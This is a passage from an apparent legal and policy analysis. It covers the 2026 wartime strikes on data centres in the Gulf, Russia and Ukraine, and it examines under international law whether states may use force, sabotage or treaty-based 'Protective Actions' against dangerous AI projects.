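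### The Iranian strikes in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, rents computing power and storage to other organisations. It groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which are separate clusters of one or more data centres. If one zone fails, customers are supposed to be able to carry on in another.

Accounts differ on how many sites Iran hit. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, counts three data centres as targets. The best count for the first days of March comes from an Amazon update of 3 March, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and that a drone landing close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the Bahrain drone was aimed at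 the data centre or at something else.

An article from Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report that another drone strike damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April. *Data center, non solo energia e acqua* (Flora, 2026), an Italian account of the year's attacks, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain data centre, but that the company never confirmed this.

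The first strike, on 1 March, knocked out about 60 Amazon services in the region, 404 Media reported. By 3 March two of the three zones in the Emirates were badly impaired. The third was running normally, though some of its services were affected because they depended on the other two. The services that failed were mostly basic ones, including rented computers, file storage, databases, and the console customers use to manage them.

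Other businesses had built services on Amazon's cloud. NDTV's *Amazon Centres To Banks, Iran's 'Target List' Of Tech Firms*, an opinion piece, names three large Emirati banks, the payments firm Hubpay and the ride-hailing company Careem among those that reported serious disruption. Snowflake, a data company, warned customers in the region in its *AWS* incident notice that they might be unable to sign in or run queries. Many of the people affected had probably never dealt with Amazon directly.

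The disruption lasted far longer than the first notices suggested. On 2 March Amazon expected restoring power in Bahrain to take at least a day. Pingoru, which tracks outages, lists the incident as resolved on 21 April, but in an update of 30 April Amazon said that neither region could yet support customers' applications and that it had suspended billing (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026). Volný's *Cloud není připraven na válku* (2026) puts Amazon's credits to customers at $150 million by the end of April. The credits depend on Amazon's prices, so customers' own losses could have been much larger.

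On 15 September, more than six months after the first strike, Amazon gave up on restoring data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report, explains that Bahrain had lost a second zone in April, and that the damage there exceeded what Amazon had designed its backups to withstand. Amazon was still working on the other two zones in the Emirates, including the one that had been running normally in March. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 and gave no date for reopening either region.

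Amazon has not published how much data it lost or whose it was, but it said that most customers had already moved by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. The permanent loss therefore fell on customers who had kept their only copy at the damaged sites.

Iran said the sites were helping its enemies. American forces were using AI against Iran, and ICT4Peace cites reports that AI-assisted systems had helped them find and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. But Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in military and intelligence work, which suggests the Guards did not know what that role was.

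The United States and Israel also struck data centres. The digital rights group SMEX cites civil society reports that they hit at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Much less is known about who lost service there.

### Russia and Ukraine

On 25 September 2026 Russia began striking the data centres of several Ukrainian companies, including Vodafone Ukraine. The Ukrainian government said about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv lost service. The next day the Russian defence ministry claimed the sites had been passing intelligence to Ukraine's armed forces. It also published a picture of a drone marked "digital detox", with the comment "mandatory". As Flora points out, an attacker can always claim that part of a shared building was military.

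Ukraine replied on 8 October with a drone strike on a data centre at Sasovo belonging to Yandex, an internet company. Within days it also hit Yandex sites at Kaluga and Vladimir. Zelensky said that Ukraine always responds "in mirror". According to Fakti's *Data Center Strikes*, an English version of a Politico report, the strikes were aimed at military planning and communications, but an official familiar with the operation said that Ukraine also wanted to show that it could carry out such attacks too.

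The second explanation would be awkward for Ukraine legally, because humanitarian law forbids reprisals against civilian objects and revenge is not a basis for self-defence. Ukraine does not need that explanation. It has been defending itself against an invasion since 2022, and a strike that weakens Russia's army serves that defence. The legal case for the Yandex strikes depends on whether they weakened the army, and nothing published so far shows that they did.

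The effects on civilians are clearer. Таралеж's Bulgarian article *Центровете за данни* reports that Ukraine disabled three of Yandex's six main data centres, disrupting taxis, food deliveries, banks and shops in Russia and internet services in several neighbouring countries. It quotes the Russian journalist Maria Kolomychenko, who thinks Russia suffered more than Ukraine because Ukraine had moved some of its data abroad after the invasion. Russian law requires companies to keep certain kinds of data in the country, and officials had pressed them to use Russian cloud services.

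If she is right, the same strike could do much more harm in one country than in another. A government estimating the harm to bystanders would need to know what else the data centre supports and how quickly its users could switch to another.

In the week of 12 October, Ukraine hit a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A senior official at the bank said its operations were unaffected, which is plausible because the site was still under construction.

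The Yandex strikes come closest to an attack on an AI project. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin writes that the three sites housed the three supercomputers Yandex uses for AI. The supercomputers contain American chips that Russia will struggle to replace, so he expects the strikes to set back Russian AI. But Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy specialist, told Politico that nobody knew the real extent of the damage. Martin also thinks the strikes will have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already years behind.

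### What the lawyers have examined

Most of the legal commentary on these attacks concerns the conduct of war (*jus in bello*), and very little concerns the right to use force (*jus ad bellum*). *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, which Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt published in Just Security in March, expressly leaves the second question aside. They explain that humanitarian law binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so a lawyer can say whether a data centre was a lawful target without deciding who was entitled to fight.

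These attacks took place in wars that had already started, and commentators had already argued at length about who had started them. The new question was whether a commercial data centre could be a lawful target. Lawyers returned to that question after the autumn strikes. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt 2026) considers how peacetime decisions about where to put data centres affect the risk to civilians, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt 2026) examines the Russian and Ukrainian justifications.

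#### When a data centre becomes a target

A data centre is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. The Just Security article applies this test to each building's own use, so Amazon's large contract with the Pentagon did not make every Amazon site a target. The attacker must have the information needed to apply the test before it attacks, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data centre to find out what was inside. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

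The article also argues that a data centre that runs or updates a military AI system during a war may be a target, but one that only trained the system before the war is not. The law of self-defence would probably lead to the same result. If the finished system has moved elsewhere, bombing the place where it was trained would not stop an attack, so the strike would fail the test of specific necessity.

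#### Civilian servers in the same building

Lawyers disagree about how to treat buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective and do not count damage to the civilian parts inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks an attacker must count that damage and try to limit it. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* goes further and argues that lawyers should assess a data centre's buildings, servers and data one by one.

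Moffet and Travers (2026) argue in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, that any bombing of a data centre with both military and civilian uses may be indiscriminate, because a missile cannot hit only the military servers. They call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They are right that the harm can spread widely, since software for hospitals, water supplies and transport may all depend on one site. But their argument would probably also make it indiscriminate to bomb a factory or railway yard that serves both military and civilian purposes, and the usual test for those under humanitarian law is whether the civilian harm is excessive.

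This dispute matters less for a state claiming self-defence, because Wilmshurst's second limb covers the physical and economic consequences of force without excluding those inside the target. A government might therefore be able to ignore the civilian servers when its air force chooses the target, but still have to count them when it justifies the whole operation.

The two bodies of law also differ on what counts as harm. Under humanitarian law, as Klonowska and Schmitt explain, inconvenience does not count. If people in Dubai cannot see their bank balances, an attacker may leave that out of the assessment unless it leads to something physical, such as severe hunger. Yet most of the harm reported from the Gulf and Russia was of this kind. It would count under Wilmshurst's test, though a few days without banking would weigh little against a serious attack. So a strike on a data centre could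 cause no excessive civilian harm under humanitarian law and still be disproportionate as self-defence.

#### The question Iran would have to answer

Iran had a better starting point than most states that claim self-defence, because it was already under attack. If the American and Israeli bombing was unlawful, Iran was entitled to defend itself against those two countries. It would still have to explain why it could use force in the Emirates and Bahrain, and how hitting the data centres there would help to stop the bombing.

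Klonowska and Schmitt found no public information that the data centres had served any of the armed forces involved, or that damaging them had affected American operations. Without such evidence, Iran's strikes would probably fail the same test that the United States failed against Iran in the oil platforms case.

### What carries over to an AI project

A government that bombed a data centre in future could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the outages. Klonowska and Schmitt note that outsiders seldom know which services a given site hosts, so the consequences are hard to predict in detail. Since March 2026, however, any government can expect that a large commercial site supports banks, payments and transport, and that some of these services will fail if the site is bombed. The government would have to count those losses when judging proportionality.

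Strikes on data centres would often harm people in other countries. The internet went down in some of Russia's neighbours when Ukraine hit Yandex. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes regional and global disruption from the strikes in the Gulf. The largest American cloud companies have customers almost everywhere, so a strike on one of their main sites could harm states that had no part in the dispute, including some the attacker claimed to be protecting.

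An AI developer may also rent computers in a country that has nothing to do with the project. UNIDIR warns that cloud computing can spread military work across neutral states and draw attacks to them. Bombing such a site would be a use of force against the host state as well as the developer's own, and the attacker would need a separate justification for the force against the host state.

Backups weaken the case for a strike even more. In the Gulf, customers with copies elsewhere mostly resumed their work, while those without them lost their data for good. AI developers usually save copies of the weights, so they would probably be in the first group. A strike could therefore destroy a small company's only records while the dangerous system survived in another city.

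Klonowska and Schmitt similarly conclude that hitting one of several sites holding military data gives the attacker only a small advantage, which makes civilian harm harder to justify. UNIDIR says lawyers should disregard backups when deciding whether a building offers a military advantage. Neither approach would help a state claiming self-defence if the system could restart elsewhere within days, because the strike would cause damage without protecting the state.

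This is less true of computing power than of data, because a copy of the weights is of little use without chips. If Martin is right about Yandex's supercomputers, destroying scarce chips can delay a developer who cannot easily buy more. The length of the delay would depend on the developer's access to chips and other data centres. Even a long delay might not justify a strike in self-defence unless the attacking state could use the time to remove the danger.

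Attacks also change how people build data centres. The Emirates is reconsidering its plans for a huge AI campus and may put some facilities underground or spread them out, Reuters reported. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* adds that OpenAI, expected to take a fifth of the campus, had still not signed a lease. In mid-October, Iran's security chief repeated the country's threat, saying that data centres would be targets if the fighting resumed. If companies do move data centres underground, the smallest effective strike would be much bigger, which would make the first limb of proportionality harder to apply.

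#### Knowing what a data centre is running

Six months after the first Iranian strike, the public still did not know whether the Amazon sites had done any work for the American or Israeli armed forces. This was despite Amazon being one of the best-known companies in the world, and despite close examination of the question by journalists and lawyers.

Klonowska and Schmitt had to reason from general rules. The United States normally requires contractors to keep its data on American territory or on its own bases, which makes military storage in the Emirates unlikely. But armed forces like to run AI close to the fighting because distance slows it down, so some military use is possible. We can't tell from this what was on the servers on 1 March. The Russian claim about Ukrainian data centres and the Ukrainian claim about Yandex are no easier to check. Zelensky suggested that the Yandex strikes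 had reduced the number of automated accounts on social media, but independent researchers disputed this.

A state that bombed a data centre to stop a dangerous AI would have to prove what the system was about to do, which would be harder than proving that the data centre had a military use. Its spies might know, but the operator's records would be better evidence. The operator would be very unlikely to hand those records over, and the strike might destroy them.

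### Wartime strikes on cloud services

These attacks are a poor guide to how well a strike on an AI project would work. No attacker said it was trying to stop the development of a dangerous system. Iran and Russia claimed that their targets provided military support, and Ukraine wanted to disrupt the Russian army and respond to strikes on its own data centres. It is largely unknown whether any of them achieved their aims, and even if we knew, we would learn little about whether bombing could end a well-funded effort to build a superintelligence.

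The figures for civilian harm are more useful, but they come from places where a war was already harming people. Gulf airspace and shipping were in chaos in March, so it is difficult to separate the harm the outages caused from the harm caused by other disruption. Companies and governments also chose what to publish. Amazon had reason to stress that most of its customers had recovered, and a government under attack has reason to stress the harm to its people.

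A strike on an AI project could do less harm than the drone attacks in the Gulf if the site was built only to train models, since it might have few outside customers and its destruction might not interrupt services such as banking. But an attacker that wanted to stop a project altogether would probably have to hit several sites at once, and perhaps the air defences around them, which could do more harm. The drones in the Gulf struck two buildings directly and damaged another, and a company with data centres all over the world still could not restore the service six months later.

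## Proposals and legal arguments for force against AI projects

People have proposed strikes to stop dangerous AI since at least 2023, though the attackers of 2026 had other aims. The proposals differ on when a state may strike and what it must try first.

### The essay in TIME

In March 2023, TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit focused on the risk of human extinction from AI. Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. He wanted them to cap the computing power anyone could use for training, including militaries, and quickly make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he argued, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue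 datacenter by airstrike" and fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his plan would probably cause. He answered on Twitter that he meant conventional weapons and had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. But he thought a country such as Russia should not be able to protect its computing cluster by threatening nuclear retaliation, so he accepted some risk of nuclear war.

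The essay was an appeal to politicians and made no legal argument. Its trigger for force is very weak under the law of self-defence, because a country that builds a cluster has not attacked anyone, and if it never joined the agreement, it has not breached it either.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a standoff in place of the worldwide ban. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They dismiss a voluntary pause because armies want the abilities that would trigger it. They also oppose an American crash programme to build superintelligence, because China would not wait for it to succeed.

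In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the leading AI powers already threaten to sabotage each other's projects, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). As a precedent, they point to the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

The paper sets out a ladder of possible attacks. A state starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run so that the finished model performs badly. Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants come next, followed by missile strikes on the same targets. At the top are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missile strikes are "likely unnecessary". They want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they don't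 need missiles, and to build large data centres far from cities in case missiles are used anyway.

Much of this fits the necessity and proportionality limits on self-defence. Necessity requires trying mild measures before violent ones, and remote sites would reduce the harm to bystanders. The most severe measures do not fit, because destroying a port or an oil refinery would not stop an AI system from attacking anyone.

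The trigger for sabotage is a bigger problem, because a state can expect it if *any* rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. Governments may really behave this way, but the ICJ held in the *Oil Platforms* case that a government's belief does not make force necessary. The paper also describes the sabotage as "preventive", and preventive force has almost no support in international law.

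In an appendix, the paper answers "No" to whether it advocates attacking other countries' AI facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues compare themselves to the analysts who described mutual assured destruction during the Cold War without wanting a nuclear war. That is a fair defence against the charge of warmongering, but it is less useful as a legal defence, because the paper also advises states to make their readiness to attack common knowledge, and threatening force is unlawful wherever using it would be.

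### Critics of deterrence by sabotage

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They rate the risk of war as high if states hold one another back by threatening sabotage and low if states agree to halt development. These ratings are their own judgement, and both work at MIRI, which favours a halt.

Their main worry is that the threat works only while states can observe and reach each other's projects. Both are probably easy now because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but new methods could change that. Leading projects would also need security weak enough for rival governments to get in but strong enough to keep terrorists out. It is hard to see how anyone could maintain that balance for long.

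If rivals could no longer see each other's work, the legal tests would also become harder to meet. A state would have weaker evidence of an attack and fewer ways to interfere quietly, so it would face more pressure to strike early on a guess.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that governments have a reason to start a preventive war if they believe that whoever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) first can take control of everyone else. AGI means a system at least as good as the best humans at every kind of thinking. They think the danger is greatest when the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its system that way. They allow that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" may help alongside cooperation.

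The same paper casts doubt on whether the winner of the race could dominate the losers. If that doubt is justified, a state might go to war to prevent domination that would never have happened. It could not then show that force had been necessary, unless a court judged it only on the evidence available when it struck.

Supporters of MAIM would reply that the threat makes war less likely, because no government will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project it expects to lose. Critics ask what happens if one government tries anyway. Mutual assured destruction was tested over decades, with some very close calls, but no government has yet had to decide whether to carry out a threat against a rival's AI project.

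### Article XII of the draft treaty

Barnett and Scher would prefer an international agreement, but the one they propose also relies on force. In November 2025 they and two colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete draft treaty with commentary. Its Article XII makes the same claim about pre-emptive self-defence as the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky co-wrote.

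A proposed treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its drafters think the rest of the world must be included too. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause might gain a couple of years before someone else did. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

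Article XII would allow the parties to take Protective Actions, which range from hacking to military strikes. Most treaties don't spell out such measures. The drafters did because they think the threat is essential to the agreement and that clear rules would make it harder to abuse.

#### What allows a state to act

A party may act on "credible evidence" that any state or other actor is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The law of self-defence requires an attack to be imminent, whereas under the treaty it is enough for development to be imminent. The acting state would not have to show that the finished system was likely to attack anyone, or when it might do so.

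A project could breach the treaty's strict rules by using more than 10<sup>24</sup> (a trillion trillion) calculations in a training run. The existing models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took at least four times as many. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research on much better training methods.

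A breach would justify force only if the activity were also aimed at superintelligence, so a university that forgot to declare its chips should be safe from attack. But a foreign government would often have to infer the aim from a project's size, and large projects can have ordinary commercial purposes.

#### Last resort and emergencies

Article XII says that Protective Actions "should be used as a last resort" and gives four examples of measures that should come first: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. This is more specific than anything the ICJ has said about necessity.

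Still, a government could impose every measure on the list without trying anything likely to work. A visa ban will not stop a training run that finishes in six weeks. The test in the Chatham House principles is instead whether any practical alternative is likely to be effective. The list also leaves out asking the other government to stop. Other articles of the draft set out procedures for clarification and inspection, but Article XII does not require a state to use them before it strikes.

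States may skip the earlier steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Any law of self-defence needs some exception of this kind, since a state under missile attack cannot be expected to negotiate first. But the drafters base Article XII on the speed of the threat, and they think AI systems that do AI research could become vastly superhuman within months or a few years. If they are right, nearly every serious project is time-sensitive, and states could almost always skip the earlier steps.

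The commentary adds that no agreement can stop a party from taking the protective action it considers necessary for its own security. This is probably true as a prediction of how states will behave, but the ICJ has refused to let governments decide for themselves what action is necessary.

#### Necessary and proportionate

Protective Actions must be "necessary and proportionate to prevent such activities". The phrase resembles existing law, but it measures force against the activities to be prevented, whereas the law of self-defence measures it against an armed attack. This matters little for the first limb of proportionality, because one can still ask how much force it takes to stop a training run.

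The draft nearly eliminates Wilmshurst's second limb, which would require the attacker to weigh the damage from a strike against the harm the finished model was expected to do. If the only way to stop a training run slightly over the limit were to destroy a building that also holds a region's hospital records, the strike could pass under the draft because it would be no larger than needed to prevent the activity. The drafters might answer that the expected harm is human extinction, but a government could say that about every project, and the limb would then never restrain anyone.

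The article names four kinds of measure: cyber sabotage, seizing chips, military action against AI hardware, and disabling facilities that directly enable AI development. The list is only illustrative, but it does not mention killing scientists, which Israel did in Iran in June 2025. The article does not rank the measures, so a duty to try hacking before bombing would have to come from the word "necessary". The commentary gives some support for such a duty, since it says airstrikes should wait until all other diplomacy has failed.

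#### Civilians

Parties must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The requirement to minimise harm to civilians resembles the duty in humanitarian law to take feasible precautions. Including essential services is useful because most of the reported harm from the Gulf strikes was lost banking, payments and data.

The last four words of the draft clause suggest that the mission comes first. But under humanitarian law, a commander must call off an attack if he expects the civilian harm to be excessive, however much the mission requires it. States could not change that rule by signing a treaty, because it protects people who have no say in what they agree. Reading the clause together with the general requirement of proportionality could avoid the conflict, but deleting the four words would be simpler.

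#### Aims, public statements and when to stop

The draft is stricter about aims than governments have recently been. A party may not use Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government, extracting resources or pursuing broader military goals. The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in February 2026, in which President Trump named regime change as a goal, would have broken this rule. However, the ban on occupation covers only permanent occupation.

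A state that acts must also publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, that explains the protective purpose, identifies the activities and assets it is targeting, and promises to stop once specified conditions are met. This would make specific necessity easier to check, because anyone could compare the stated targets with what the state hit. In 1987 the American navy hit one Iranian platform as a "target of opportunity", which would be difficult under this rule. But the statement need not include any evidence, and it would not replace the report that Article 51 requires states to send to the Security Council immediately.

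The action must end without delay once the coalition certifies that the activities have stopped, inspectors verify that the chips have been destroyed or surrendered, or the acting state decides the threat is over. These conditions are sensible, and they rule out bombing to a fixed schedule. But they depend on a certification or decision, whereas the right of self-defence ends when the attack is over or averted. A government might therefore shut its project down and still be attacked while inspectors were checking.

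#### Review and retaliation

The treaty's Executive Council would review every Protective Action. If it found one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could require extra monitoring, take away the offender's AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against the offender. Self-defence has no comparable review process today, and most uses of force never reach a court.

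But the review comes after the strike, and the Council's first members would be the United States and China, probably the two countries most likely to carry one out. The listed remedies do not include compensation for the victim. Oddly, the treaty would require the Executive Council's consensus to send inspectors into a suspected site at short notice, but would let a single party bomb the site without asking anyone.

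The parties would promise not to treat a Protective Action that meets the article's requirements as aggression or as a justification for force, and not to retaliate. This is meant to stop a strike from turning into a war, but it would also require a party whose data centre had just been bombed to give up its right of self-defence before anyone had reviewed the attack. That party would be quick to conclude that the attack did not meet the requirements and that the promise therefore did not apply.

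### Whether a treaty can authorise force

Article XII adds to a state's rights only if it allows more force than Article 51 does, and its parties would then need another legal basis for the extra force. The obvious basis is consent, since a government may agree to foreign military action on its own territory.

#### States that join

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over those under any other treaty. This rule would most clearly affect the promise not to retaliate. If the Security Council ordered sanctions against a state that had carried out a strike, the parties would have to impose them regardless of Article XII. The rule applies less clearly to the permission to strike, which is not an obligation, but a treaty cannot release its parties from the Charter's ban on force against states outside the treaty.

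A more serious difficulty is that, if Article XII authorised aggression, the whole treaty could be void under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The convention voids any treaty that, when it is made, conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The UN's International Law Commission counts the ban on aggression among these rules. The offending clause cannot be removed to save the rest of the treaty, so the chip monitoring and training limits could be void too. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts many of its provisions as customary law.

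A court would probably try to avoid that result by reading Article XII narrowly, and the article's references to Article 51, necessity and proportionality would support that reading. Consent would also help, because a state that agreed in advance to strikes on forbidden data centres could hardly call them aggression, at least while it remained a party.

It is doubtful whether a government can consent to a strike so far in advance. If it orders its air defences to fire at the incoming aircraft, it is no longer consenting in any ordinary sense. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each take "action" to restore its constitutional order. Turkey relied on this when it invaded in 1974. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention on the island, and lawyers still disagree about whether "action" included force.

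Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, is a better precedent. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Members thus accepted in advance that foreign troops might enter their territory against their government's will, which is roughly what Article XII requires of its parties.

The Union's power differs from Article XII in two ways. The Assembly of the Union's heads of state and government must decide to use it, whereas Article XII lets each party decide alone. Its grounds are atrocities that the law already treats as crimes, not the making of a dangerous product. Even so, lawyers dispute whether the Union would need the Security Council's permission, which Article 53 of the Charter requires for enforcement action by regional organisations. The Union has never used the power. In January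 2016 its leaders declined to send troops to Burundi against the government's wishes.

#### States that stay out or leave

Consent cannot justify a strike on a state that never joined the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state unless that state expressly accepts them in writing. A commenter under a repost of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* made a similar point, saying they knew of no treaty that allows force against an outside state unless it attacks a member first. The commenter was not a legal authority, but the objection is sound. NATO members can defend one another only because each already has that right under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

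The draft treaty covers non-parties anyway, though its wording does not quite work because it refers to a non-party acting "in violation of" articles that do not bind it. A state could withdraw after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. It would still face Protective Actions afterwards if it tried to build a superintelligence. The commentary's precedent is North Korea, which the UN sanctioned after its 2006 nuclear test although it had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions using powers that a group of treaty members does not have.

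The commentary's other precedents have similar weaknesses. The commentary cites the Council's own powers, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. The last three show that states have attacked weapons programmes, but they don't show that other states accepted a right to do so.

The North Korean case suggests that a Security Council resolution would be a better legal route than self-defence. The draft treaty assumes that the United States and China agree to stop superintelligence everywhere. If they did, neither would veto such a resolution, and only Britain, France and Russia could still block it. A resolution could bind countries that had never signed the treaty and could authorise force without any claim of self-defence. The draft lists an appeal to the Council as one of several steps to try before acting, but in its own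 scenario a resolution could provide most of the legal authority that Article XII lacks.

### What lawyers have written

Legal scholars have written much less about force against AI projects than strategists have. The closest treatment is a Lieber Institute post in which Corn and Jensen ask whether the United States could corrupt the data on which China trains its models. They think this would rarely amount to a use of force, so the attacker would not need to claim self-defence.

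The attacker would still have to respect the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen judge coercion by the result the saboteur intends, so quietly making a model worse may be coercion if the purpose is to dictate what China does, but otherwise may not be. They also doubt that the United States could justify the sabotage as a countermeasure, because in most cases China's research breaks no rule that would entitle the United States to respond. They say they do not advocate any of this.

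Their analysis suggests that the lower part of the MAIM ladder could be lawful. Covert sabotage is easiest to defend when it only slows a project down. But MAIM looks much more like coercion, because it depends on rivals knowing that sabotage will follow if they race ahead, and its purpose is to make them give up. Open cyberattacks that damage power plants would be harder still to justify, since they could count as force.

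Grimal and Pollard's 2022 article, *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, proposes loosening the law so that a state could use force against a grave threat that is not imminent. In their proposal, AI is the decision-maker rather than the target. An "embodied" AI system, meaning one that acts through a physical machine, would be allowed to authorise the force.

Grimal and Pollard give the example of a threat seen in 2021 that might not materialise until 2029. Force in 2021 can hardly be a last resort, because eight years remain to try something else. They answer that a sufficiently powerful AI could work out how events would unfold and apply the necessity test as if it were already 2029. It would also estimate the consequences of the war, and could act early if that was likely to cause less harm. They compare it to a chess engine that calculates the opening, middle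 and end of a game.

They call their position "highly provocative" and accept that pre-emptive force of this kind is generally considered unlawful. Much of the article is about propaganda rather than bombing. They think that states already spend years trying to weaken rivals through influence campaigns, and that this is a kind of pre-emptive self-defence the law may tolerate.

The chess comparison is the weak point, because chess players can see the whole board and the rules never change, while governments hide their plans and change their minds. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on some geopolitical questions, but those forecasters give odds and are often wrong. Even if AI becomes as good at prediction as Grimal and Pollard hope, a system that can foresee an attack eight years away should also be able to find the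 offer or treaty that would prevent it, which would make force unnecessary.

Applied to AI projects, the proposal would let one country's AI decide that another country's AI had to be destroyed. The other government could not check the calculation, and a court would struggle to check it years later.

A search of one large preprint archive found no legal paper from 2025 or 2026 that applies the law of self-defence to AI projects, but most legal scholarship appears elsewhere, so one may exist. The nearest result, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), examines whether international law obliges states to regulate AI. It relies partly on the right to life, which forbids the arbitrary taking of life, and argues that even a legitimate aim such as medical research or national defence could never justify AI development that ended in human extinction.

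This would give other states a legal complaint against a government that let a reckless project continue. They could protest, demand regulation and perhaps take countermeasures such as suspending a trade agreement. They could not bomb the project on that ground, because a government that fails to regulate a company has not launched an armed attack.

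## Whether means short of force are available

Even if an AI project is about to launch an armed attack, the threatened state may use force only if no practical alternative is likely to stop it. A court would ask how much time was left, who else could have stopped the attack in that time, and whether bombing was more likely to work.

Whether a state had alternatives to force depends on the months before a strike as well as the final day. A state that learned of the danger in January and told nobody until June would struggle to argue that it had no time for diplomacy. Governments have not openly tried most of the alternatives against a foreign AI project, so much of the evidence about them comes from arms control and sanctions.

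### A complaint with evidence

The quickest alternative is to tell the other government what the evidence shows and ask it to stop. This takes little effort, and in the *Oil Platforms* case the ICJ counted it against the United States that it had not complained to Iran. A useful complaint has to be specific, because officials cannot check a general protest about their country's AI programme. If they are given the address of a data centre, a date and a description of the activity, they can send someone to look.

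States have interrupted a dangerous project by sharing evidence before. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing an underground nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations, and Western governments put pressure on South Africa. The two superpowers were bitter rivals, but neither had to use force. The pressure prevented the test but did not end the programme, and South Africa went on to build six bombs in secret.

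Under Article XI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a state with a concern notifies the other government, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters based this procedure, allows ten days for clarification. The drafters think even five may be too long, but they hope the process is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they use force.

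No such deadline binds anyone today, but a state that expected an attack in two weeks could follow the same timetable voluntarily, and one that expected an attack in two days could ask for an answer within hours. Silence or an evasive reply would then help the state show that complaining had failed.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans say "super intelligence" where the Chinese say "AI". President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so this wording does not mean that the two countries are discussing superintelligence in the stricter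 sense. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

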